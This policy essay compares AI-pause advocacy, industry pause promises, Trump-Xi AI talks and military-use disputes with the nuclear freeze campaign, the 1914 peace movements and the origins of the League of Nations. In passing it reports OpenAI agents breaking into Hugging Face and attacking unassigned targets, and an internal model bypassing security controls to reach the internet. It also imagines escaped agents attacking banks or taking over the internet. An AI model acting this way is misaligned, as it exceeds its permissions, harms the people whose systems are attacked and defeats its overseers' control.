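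Lovely's example answers part of Leicht's argument. An expert wrote the demand and a mass movement campaigned for it, so advocates may not have to choose between expert work and mass support. The demand also stayed the same for years while the weapons changed. Campaigners for an AI freeze can also copy the movement's ballot measures. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026) notes that AI questions were already on the ballot this November.

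Conservatives remember the nuclear freeze campaign as a strategic mistake. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) calls the people who want to freeze AI its "most dogmatic opponents" and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Peter Huessy, writing for the military news site Warrior Maven, argues that a freeze would have left the Soviet SS-20 missiles in place while stopping the American missiles meant to counter them. The Soviet Union, he says, would then have had little reason to sign the 1987 treaty that eliminated both.

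Huessy also describes a House debate in which supporters could not say which parts of a B-52 bomber the freeze covered. They had to adjourn and write a fifty-page paper explaining why the air force could replace the engines but not the wings. An AI freeze would quickly run into the same problem. Lawmakers would have to settle questions that a slogan can leave open, such as whether a company could keep improving a finished model, give it better tools or run more copies of it. These are the kind of changing technical details that Leicht thinks a crowd will handle badly.

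The strategic objection applies less neatly to AI. American companies are ahead, so a freeze would preserve an American lead, and China would have more reason to complain. Investors and customers would also lose something if AI development stopped, whereas very few people would have lost anything in daily life if their government had stopped building warheads.

Irreplaceable oversimplifies when it tells its supporters that after the march of 1982 "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it. The new American missiles reached Europe that autumn, during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. The treaty came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

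The election of 1984 should also make campaigners cautious about polls. A large majority of Americans told pollsters that they supported a freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, supported one too, but Reagan opposed it and won forty-nine states. However, Reagan had given a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union early that year, and he had told protesters in 1982 that he was with them in wanting to prevent nuclear war. Many of his own voters wanted a freeze, and he may have softened his position partly so that they wouldn't have to choose between him and a freeze.

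## What happened to international cooperation under pressure

The peace organizations of 1914 had only twelve days between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia on July 23 and Britain's declaration of war on Germany on August 4, while the nuclear freeze campaigners had years to try to influence Reagan. The peace organizations were more active in those twelve days than their reputation suggests, but they had planned their main meetings for later in the summer.

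### July 23 to August 4, 1914

Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia surprised almost everyone. Franz Ferdinand had been murdered nearly a month earlier, and Austria-Hungary had kept its plans quiet. On July 25, the day Serbia replied, the leaders of the German Social Democratic Party condemned the ultimatum and called for protest meetings. Several hundred thousand Germans attended them over the next few days.

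Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28. The next day the leaders of the Second International began an emergency meeting in Brussels. Hugo Haase came from Germany, Jean Jaurès from France and Keir Hardie from Britain. Victor Adler, the Austrian socialist leader, told them his party could do nothing to stop the war with Serbia. The leaders moved their next congress from Vienna in late August to Paris on August 9. On the evening of July 29, Jaurès and Haase appeared together before a huge, cheering crowd.

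Before Jaurès left Brussels on July 30, he told the Belgian socialist Émile Vandervelde that the crisis would have its ups and downs but was bound to be settled. He had two hours until his train, so he went to a museum to look at Flemish paintings. Georges Haupt's *Socialism and the Great War* (1972) shows that most of the leaders in Brussels also expected the crisis to pass. They had some reason to expect this, since Europe had got through two crises over Morocco and two Balkan wars in the previous nine years.

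The council of the International Peace Bureau met in Brussels on July 31 under its president, the Belgian senator Henri La Fontaine, and appealed for mediation. By then Russia was mobilizing its whole army, and Germany had declared a state of "imminent danger of war". That evening Belgium called up its troops, and in Paris a nationalist named Raoul Villain shot Jaurès dead in a café.

On August 1 Germany declared war on Russia. The German Social Democrats had sent Hermann Müller to Paris to find out whether they and the French Socialists could vote the same way when their governments asked for war money. Müller said he thought a German vote in favor was out of the question. The French deputies told him they would vote for the money if Germany attacked France. Neither side could make promises for its party, and Müller went home.

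Church leaders from several countries had chosen that weekend for a peace conference at Konstanz, in southern Germany, funded by Carnegie's Church Peace Union. Only about half of the expected delegates got there. On August 2 they prayed, set up a committee to promote friendship through the churches and sent an appeal to Europe's rulers. They left the next day on a train that the Kaiser's aunt, Grand Duchess Luise of Baden, had helped arrange, and some of them finished the meeting in London. Catholics had planned a similar conference at Liège, in Belgium, for August 10, but the German army attacked the city on August 5.

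In London, Norman Angell and his followers had set up a Neutrality League at the end of July. The League distributed about half a million leaflets, by its own count, and bought newspaper advertisements urging readers to keep Britain out of "a wicked and stupid war". In a letter to *The Times* on August 1, Angell argued that fighting Germany would help Russia dominate Europe, which he considered the worse danger. Hardie and other labor leaders spoke to a large antiwar crowd in Trafalgar Square the next day. Germany invaded Belgium on August 4 and Britain declared war that night, ending Angell's campaign very soon after its advertisements appeared.

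The German Social Democratic deputies met on August 3 and decided, by 78 votes to 14, to support funding for the war. Haase was one of the fourteen, but he accepted party discipline and read the party's statement of support in parliament on August 4. The French socialists voted for their own government's war funding the same day, a few hours after Jaurès's funeral.

### Why so few held out

A few more weeks would have helped, because the Paris congress might have met and Müller could have returned with instructions. But the socialists had had years to decide what to do. In 1910 Hardie and the French deputy Édouard Vaillant had proposed a general strike against war, concentrated in industries such as arms, mining and transportation. The International put off the decision, which was on the agenda for the congress planned for Vienna in August 1914. The liberal societies had no emergency plan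 either, apart from sending appeals.

The governments' claims of self-defense did more damage. Germans could point out that Russia had mobilized first, the French that Germany had declared war on them, and the Belgians that Germany had invaded. Most liberal pacifists had always accepted wars of self-defense, and many socialists did too. The German socialist party had hated the tsar's autocracy for decades, so a war against Russia was the easiest kind to justify to its members. Neither movement had an agreed way to decide who was the aggressor, so most members accepted what their own government told them.

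The governments also controlled most of the information. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took care to let Russia mobilize first, partly because he needed the Social Democrats' support. On August 1 Admiral Georg von Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, wrote in his diary that the government had succeeded very well in making Germany look like the victim. Two days later Germany justified its declaration of war on France with a false report that French planes had bombed the Nuremberg area. In Britain, Parliament learned only on August 3 how far the government's naval understanding with France had gone.

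Dissent was also becoming dangerous. The German army gained emergency powers over newspapers and meetings on July 31. The Social Democrats feared a ban and sent two leaders to Switzerland with the party's funds. Jaurès had been killed, and in 1919 a French jury acquitted his killer and the court ordered Jaurès's widow to pay the costs. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell in 1918 for an article.

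But fear cannot explain most of what happened. The French interior ministry had a list of about 2,500 people, many of them antimilitarists, to arrest if war came. On August 1 it decided not to use the list because it judged that the unions would cooperate, and they did. Léon Jouhaux, whose union federation had long threatened a general strike against war, spoke at Jaurès's funeral in favor of defending France.

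Gustave Hervé, a French socialist who had urged workers to answer mobilization with an uprising, probably underwent the most complete conversion. He became a fierce supporter of the war within days. In Britain the classicist Gilbert Murray signed an appeal for neutrality, then changed his mind after Sir Edward Grey's speech on August 3 and later wrote a defense of Grey's policy. When the council of the Peace Bureau met again in January 1915, its members could not agree on what to say about the invasion of Belgium.

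Some people did resist the pressure to support the war. Ramsay MacDonald resigned as leader of the Labour Party's members of parliament rather than support it. Karl Liebknecht voted with his party for war funding in August, but in December he cast the only vote against more. The German pastor Friedrich Siegmund-Schultze and the British Quaker Henry Hodgkin promised each other at Cologne station, on their way home from Konstanz, that they would keep working for peace, and both did.

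The two socialists in the Serbian parliament voted against war funding although Austria-Hungary had plainly attacked their country. They saw the war as part of a larger struggle among capitalist powers, so who fired first did not matter to them. Most of those who resisted had similar reasons, which did not depend on that week's news. But even a firm rule did not guarantee resistance; about a third of British Quaker men of military age joined the armed forces despite their church's pacifist teaching.

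### From Bletchley to Delhi

Pressure from elections and investment has changed the AI summits a great deal, even though they have faced no crisis like August 1914.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Notable absences | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None among those attending | Serious risks from frontier AI |
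| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and wider access |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain | Investment, access and sustainability |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | None of the leading AI powers | Development and the benefits of AI |

Britain organized the first summit around catastrophic risk, but fifteen months later it would not sign the Paris statement. It complained that the text was not practical enough and did not deal properly with national security. The American objection was almost the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned against too much regulation. France used the summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment.

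The United States and China both signed the joint statements at Bletchley and in Delhi, but neither statement required them to do anything specific. In Delhi, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. A series of meetings can keep growing while it loses its original subject, as also happened when the second Hague conference left armaments off its formal agenda.

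The summits did produce some useful work. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, which has since appeared in two full editions. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set limits on the risks they would accept. The research group METR later counted twelve companies that had published such frameworks.

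### Trump and Xi in Washington and Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

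The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, an analyst in Beijing, saw this as an effort to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders. But the summit produced no major breakthrough. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Trump had said earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University suggests that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a means of competition to take "aggressive action together".

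Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the main result on AI the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one side's account of a private conversation, and it leaves open what counts as a major action or as human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to a narrower version of the principle in November 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

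Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. So the two countries had an incident channel, a dialogue and a general idea about human control, but no binding limit on what either could build.

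Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centers. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between competing with China and agreeing on human control of weapons. He may be right, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 during an arms race. But the AI race depends on chips, which the dialogue has not covered.

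Friendly meetings are weak evidence that cooperation will last. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug at the airport and quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". In June 1914 a squadron of British battleships visited the German naval base at Kiel for a week of parties and yacht races. The Kaiser, an honorary British admiral, boarded the flagship in his British uniform. The squadron was still there when news came of the assassination in Sarajevo.

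### Promises to pause

In 2023, AI companies began making conditional promises to stop. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The sixteen companies in Seoul similarly promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit. Each company would set its own limit, just as each government before 1914 could decide what counted as a vital interest.

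Competition soon weakened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a political climate in which national competitiveness had come to matter more than precaution.

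An employee who joined Anthropic because of its old promise could reasonably feel cheated. But the company's reasoning was not absurd, because a pause by one careful company may only leave the race to less careful ones. Many socialists reasoned similarly in 1914, since a strike in Germany alone might only have helped the Russian army.

Four months later, Anthropic argued that everyone would be better off if a slowdown or temporary pause in AI development were at least possible. The San Mateo Daily Journal contrasts this with OpenAI's position that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.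 Some wanted an actual slowdown, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

On September 12 the heads of the companies joined in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this had greatly sped up progress since the summer. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also attacked targets nobody had given them, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

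Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety work and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where there were legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting.

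Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. This was remarkable because some of these men dislike each other so much. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know it was a bid to capture the regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares, and he doubted that an industry should police itself.

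The companies have partly met Sacks's challenge. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators have started work too.

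These are real sacrifices, and companies made them while competing hard. They are also small and easy to reverse. Fourteen days is slightly longer than the crisis of 1914 took to go from ultimatum to world war, but it is a short time in which to understand a new kind of model. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much earlier training would otherwise have begun. Evaluators may eventually be able to answer such questions, which makes the promise involving them the most valuable. They can tell outsiders what a company knows about its own models before an accident reveals it. In 1914, nobody inside the German chancellery was telling outsiders what the government knew.

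The claim of self-defense is as strong in AI as it was in 1914. Amodei wrote in September that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, so a six-month lead would allow a six-month slowdown before they had to race again. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

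The Chinese Communist Party plays the role in this argument that the tsar played for German Social Democrats. Both fears have a basis, since Russia was an autocracy with a huge army and China is a one-party state with capable AI companies. But such a threat can be used to justify almost any step, and the people making the argument also decide how large the threat is. An independent, public estimate of the American lead would at least let others check their assessment.

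### Military use and the Pentagon

AI companies have mostly weakened their promises about military work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage. It removed that promise in February 2025. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, and by the end of that year it was working on drone defense with the arms maker Anduril. Both companies said democracies needed help from their technology firms, which is another claim of self-defense.

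Anthropic was never pacifist either. It gave intelligence and defense agencies access to its Claude models, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. But Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers allow all lawful uses and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

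Amodei refused. The department's case deserves consideration, because elected governments are supposed to decide how armies operate, and a supplier usually can't tell an army which lawful orders to follow. Officials also said they had no plans for the two uses that worried Anthropic. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could make surveillance possible on a scale lawmakers had not foreseen.

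Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously given to foreign companies it distrusted. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. Altman said the agreement protected the same principles, but critics found the wording too loose, and OpenAI tightened it a few days later. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

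This is the clearest recent case of a company keeping a promise despite severe punishment. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over OpenAI's agreement. The punishment did not ruin Anthropic, which went public nine months later at a record valuation. Nobody in 1914 could have refused a government, been punished that severely and come out richer. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might not have dared to refuse. Officials also had other ways to hurt Anthropic. In June, the commerce department forced it to withdraw two models.

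But Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the department, which had other suppliers. A competitor signed within hours. The administration seems to have since accepted part of Anthropic's point. In November, Bessent presented human involvement in major military actions as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, nine months after the government punished Anthropic for insisting on something similar in a contract.

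### A hotline in 1914

European governments had plenty of ways to talk in July 1914. They had ambassadors in each other's capitals and a telegraph network, and the Kaiser and the tsar wrote to each other directly. On July 26 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested a conference in London with the German, French and Italian ambassadors. Germany refused because it did not want to put Austria-Hungary before what it called a court of arbitration, and faster communication would not have changed that answer.

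It was also hard to know who spoke for a government. On July 30 Bethmann Hollweg was pressing Vienna to accept mediation while Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, was urging it to mobilize against Russia at once. The Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, reportedly asked, "Who rules in Berlin?" Even with a hotline to Berlin, Vienna would have heard opposite advice depending on which of the two men answered.

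Clearing up a misunderstanding can even make things worse. On the afternoon of August 1, the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser ordered Moltke to stop the advance in the west and send the army against Russia, which left Moltke close to tears. That night King George V telegraphed that there must have been some mistake. The Kaiser then told Moltke he could do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

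Better communication might have helped in two places. Grey did not tell the German ambassador clearly until July 29 that Britain would probably fight on France's side if Germany and France went to war. An earlier warning might have made Bethmann Hollweg more careful while Austria-Hungary could still have backed down. Russia and Germany also needed a way to tell a precaution from an attack. The tsar told the Kaiser that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued, and he may well have meant it. But the German war plan depended on attacking before Russia was ready, and Germany could not check that the Russian army would stay where it was. Only an agreement made in advance, with observers and limits on mobilization, could have solved that problem.

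The channel that Trump and Xi have agreed on would be more useful for an accident. If a group of AI agents escaped from an American company and started breaking into Chinese banks, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers. An American official could use the channel to explain what had happened and send the technical details needed to stop the agents. The North Sea shooting of 1904 was this kind of crisis, because neither government had wanted it and both could accept an inquiry into the facts.

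That inquiry finished about two months after the admirals first met, but AI agents can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. American officials would also have to admit that a company had lost control of its system, perhaps before they were sure, and Chinese officials would have to believe them. The two governments could prepare by agreeing on what counts as an incident, naming the people who must answer, and practicing with invented cases. They also need to make sure that calls are answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defense minister, and Beijing declined.

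## What the peace movement left behind and who used it

A few weeks after Britain entered the war, the Cambridge classicist Goldsworthy Lowes Dickinson, who could do nothing to stop it, sketched a plan for a league of nations to keep the peace afterwards. By November 1914 he had brought together a small study group under James Bryce, a former British ambassador in Washington. Much of what the group proposed was in the Treaty of Versailles, signed less than five years later.

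### Lunch at the National Liberal Club

Most members of the Bryce Group already knew one another. *Precursors* (Kaiga, 2021) traces the British campaign for a league to friendships made at Oxford and Cambridge and in a few London clubs and societies. The economist John A. Hobson and the political scientist Graham Wallas had met at Oxford and moved in the circles of the socialist Fabian Society. Richard Cross was the business manager of the *Nation*, a liberal weekly whose staff and guests had lunch together every week, usually at the National Liberal Club. Most of the campaigners were between forty and fifty, too old to fight.

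These men were on the edge of the organized peace movement. Willoughby Dickinson, a member of parliament who had been at the church conference in Konstanz that August, was closer to it than most of the others. They were all internationalists, and Kaiga describes how the war moved them from moral arguments to institutional ones. Before 1914 British liberals had mostly expected public opinion to become more peaceful as people became better informed. After seeing how the public welcomed the war, Hobson wrote that "public opinion and a common sense of justice are found inadequate safeguards". He now wanted an international authority that could impose a boycott or, if necessary, use force.

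The group finished its "Proposals for the Avoidance of War" in February 1915 and circulated them privately. Under them, member states would send legal disputes to the Hague court and all others to a new Council of Conciliation. They would not fight until they had done so, or for six months after the council had reported. If a member attacked another in breach of these rules, the rest would support the victim by diplomatic, economic or military means. But if a member rejected the council's advice, the others would only have to discuss what to do.

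Arthur Ponsonby, a Liberal member of parliament, opposed the use of force because he thought it would turn every war into a European war, and because both sides in a war usually believe they are acting rightly. Bryce told him this was the strongest case against force he had seen and that he agreed with most of it, but he kept the clause because he thought the plan would look pointless without it. The group was modest about what it could achieve, and one title it considered was "Proposals for Reducing the Number of Future Wars".

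### Other plans of 1915

Bryce's group sent its draft to Theodore Marburg, a former American ambassador to Belgium, who helped organize the League to Enforce Peace. Its founders met at Independence Hall in Philadelphia on June 17, 1915, and made William Howard Taft their president. They proposed that member states jointly use economic and military force against any member that went to war without first taking its dispute to a court or a council. They did not propose to enforce the ruling, so a country that lost its case could still go to war without facing the penalty. Even so, this was a much bigger commitment than the one the Senate had refused Taft in 1912.

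The Central Organization for a Durable Peace began at The Hague that April, when a Dutch antiwar council brought together more than thirty people from ten countries, including Germany, Belgium and Britain. They left aside the question of how to end the war and unanimously adopted a minimum program for afterward, which Bourne (1916), in *Towards an enduring peace*, reprints. It called for:

- no transfer of territory against the wishes of the people living there
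- equal treatment for all nations' trade in the colonies
- regular Hague conferences, a permanent court and a permanent council of conciliation, with joint diplomatic, economic or military action against a state that fought instead of using them
- agreed reductions in armaments
- parliamentary control of foreign policy and an end to secret treaties

An International Congress of Women met in the same city three weeks later. It demanded many of the same things, and votes for women, but it wanted to put only "social, moral and economic pressure" on a state that took up arms. The International Peace Bureau, the oldest of these organizations, wanted alliances banned and the arms factories taken over. Its program, as Bourne prints it, has no penalty for an aggressor.

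In *Britain and the Intellectual Origins of the League of Nations, 1914-1919*, a review of Kaiga's book, Davies (2022) complains that Kaiga gives too much credit to a few well-connected British men. The women's congress sent envoys, among them the Scottish suffragist Chrystal Macmillan, to put its proposals to heads of state, including Woodrow Wilson. The Belgians Henri La Fontaine and Paul Otlet had detailed plans of their own and influenced British writers such as Leonard Woolf. Davies is probably right, because so many groups reached similar conclusions within a few months that no single one can have been essential.

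### What reached Geneva and The Hague

The British Foreign Office set up a committee under the judge Lord Phillimore in 1918 to study a postwar organization. The committee considered the private plans, and its reports became a basis for the talks in Paris on the League of Nations Covenant.

| Element | Before the war | Plans of 1915 | The League |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A list of arbitrators, and a 1907 draft for permanent judges | The Hague court, or a new permanent one | A permanent court, from 1922 |
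| Disputes unsuited to judges | Voluntary commissions of inquiry | A council of conciliation | The League Council |
| Delay before fighting | Usually a year, under Bryan's treaties | Six months after the council's report, in Bryce's plan | Three months after a ruling or report |
| Penalty for fighting too soon | None | Joint economic or military action | A boycott, with military action if the Council recommended it |
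| Armaments | Limits were "extremely desirable" | Agreed reductions | A promise to reduce, without figures |

Wilson did not want to build on The Hague. American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation* says that other members of the drafting committee put the prewar experience with arbitration into the Covenant despite his low opinion of it. Wertheim (2012), in *The League of Nations*, argues that the League's British and American designers defined their vision in opposition to the lawyers' ideal. The largest American and French groups had wanted a world under legal codes, with judges whose authority governments would back by force. The designers feared that such a system would hinder a growing common feeling among nations. Elihu Root's colleagues could therefore feel that they had lost, even though governments had finally created a league.

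They did better with the court. In 1907 the Americans, on Root's instructions, had proposed a permanent court, but the proposal failed over how to choose the judges. In 1920 the League appointed a committee of jurists to try again. *Permanent Court of International Justice* lists Root and Phillimore among the committee's members and notes that they had no instructions from their governments. The committee started from the 1907 draft. Root and Phillimore solved the problem of choosing judges by requiring each one to win separate majorities in the League's Assembly, where every state had a vote, and its Council, which the great powers dominated.

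The court first sat in 1922, in the Peace Palace that Carnegie had paid for. The jurists had also wanted to let any member sue another without its consent, but the governments removed that provision, as they had before the war. The United States never joined, despite Root's efforts. The International Court of Justice now works in the same building under nearly the same statute.

Some people from the peace movement also worked on the institutions that came after the war. *Christian Lange, Andrew Carnegie, and the Arc of Internationalism* (de Waal and Carothers, 2021) describes how the Germans seized the Inter-Parliamentary Union's office in Brussels and how Carnegie's money saved the Union from bankruptcy. Lange, the Norwegian who ran the Union, later spent ten years reporting on the League for the Carnegie Endowment. The article also calls the historian James Shotwell, a later president of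 the endowment, the chief architect of the International Labour Organization. "An architect" might be fairer, because the endowment published the article about its own past and British civil servants did much of the drafting for the labour organization.

### From arbitration to the blockade

The main change during the war was the turn to sanctions. Prewar arbitration treaties had no penalties, but Article 16 of the League Covenant required members to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its rules. France wanted the League to have its own armed forces. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* reports that Britain and the United States blocked this, which left the boycott as the main weapon.

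The idea had some prewar roots. In his 1910 Nobel speech, Theodore Roosevelt proposed a League of Peace that would use force if necessary. Norman Angell, who had argued that economic ties made conquest useless, contributed a piece on "economic coercion" to Bourne's collection. If countries depended on one another that much, threatening to cut one off might restrain it.

The wartime blockade made economic sanctions look practical. *The Economic Weapon*, by the historian Nicholas Mulder, estimates that malnutrition made worse by the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in Germany and at least as many in Ottoman Greater Syria (summarized in Tocqueville21, 2022). Officials on both sides came to believe that the blockade had won the war. Mulder thinks they were wrong, but they still believed it when they wrote the League of Nations Covenant. The peace movement had set out to replace force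 with law, but the Covenant relied on the threat of hunger for enforcement.

Sanctions had some effect. When Greece invaded Bulgaria in 1925, the League told it to withdraw, implicitly threatening penalties, and it did. Farrell (2022), in *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*, credits Mulder with showing that the League was neither ridiculous nor doomed. But when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members left oil out of their boycott, and Italy completed its conquest within eight months. Mulder also argues that fear of another blockade encouraged Germany and Japan to seize territory with the raw materials they lacked, which supports Ponsonby's claim that the threat of force could make a conflict larger.

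### How much the war did

The history of the court comes close to a natural experiment. Governments had nearly the same draft in 1907 and 1920, and many of the same lawyers were involved, but the draft succeeded only the second time. In between, the war had made governments want a league, and the league gave them two bodies that could elect judges. The lawyers' earlier work probably saved several years and settled what kind of court it would be, but they could not have created the court without the war.

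The League came about mainly because of the war. British officials cared most about making governments hold a conference before they fought. They would have wanted this without any peace society, because Germany had refused the conference Edward Grey proposed in July 1914. The prewar movement and its heirs supplied most of the other parts, such as arbitration, inquiries and the delay before fighting. Without their work, there would probably still have been some kind of league, with a less developed legal side.

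### Leicht's case for reacting

Anton Leicht, who also opposes building a mass movement for AI safety, thinks advocates should plan for a similar moment. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that it is nearly impossible to reach meaningful agreements before AI becomes very powerful. He would put most of the effort into preparing for agreements made in response to events.

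His first reason is that no important country wants a deal the others could accept. The United States has most of the frontier companies and controls much of the chip supply, so it can regulate AI at home if it wants to. It would distrust any process led by China. Both countries would have to let outsiders near their most valuable secrets to prove they were complying, and better verification technology does not remove that political obstacle. Smaller powers have little leverage, and a treaty they proposed might look like an attempt to catch up.

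Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. As evidence, Leicht cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split European Union members between tiers. He thinks governments that understood the stakes would have fought much harder over their places.

The last problem is speed, because a government reconsiders what it wants each time it realizes that AI is more important than it had thought. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. When AI became a political issue, though still a niche one, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers and reopened old compromises, and the law almost failed to pass. A global treaty would take longer to negotiate and face more of these reversals.

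Leicht therefore expects leaders to make narrow deals at emergency summits, for example after an AI-assisted cyberattack or when a race has become too expensive. He thinks advocates should have proposals "in the drawer" that officials can use at a "2am top-level crisis meeting". The proposals should be short, use the language of the relevant policy area, and come in parts that leaders can adopt separately. He also wants countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn more about AI before they are needed.

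Leicht wrote this before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in 2026, and their agreements partly support him. The two governments dealt with each other directly, on narrow subjects, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the agreements also partly contradict him, because he had written that the United States did not want other countries to do anything more on AI, and it evidently wanted an incident channel with China.

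### Washington, Versailles and Tehran

Leicht opens his essay with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan kept competing to build battleships. In his account, reasonable arguments failed to stop them until Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States no longer needed so many ships.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by naming the ships that the United States, Britain and Japan should each scrap. The treaty signed in February 1922 set a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for their battleships, gave France and Italy smaller shares, and allowed almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide. The naval race moved partly to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it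 would end its participation, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

Cost was certainly the main reason governments agreed, but Leicht is too dismissive of argument. Senator William Borah called for a naval conference in December 1920, and churches, women's organizations and peace groups campaigned for it. The Senate backed his proposal unanimously the following spring. The negotiators also acted when the expense became painful, without waiting for a disaster at sea, which would have been a harder condition to meet.

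He uses the Versailles treaty of 1919 as a warning about agreements made in anger. He writes that leaders pushed experts aside to punish Germany, and that the result contributed to the collapse of German democracy. Many historians would object that the collapse came fourteen years later, after the Depression, and that the peace terms were only one cause. But Versailles supports his advice better than he notices. The reparations clauses were hurried, and the negotiators could not agree on a total. The same treaty contained the League Covenant, which had many faults, but haste was not the main one, because people had been preparing drafts since 1914.

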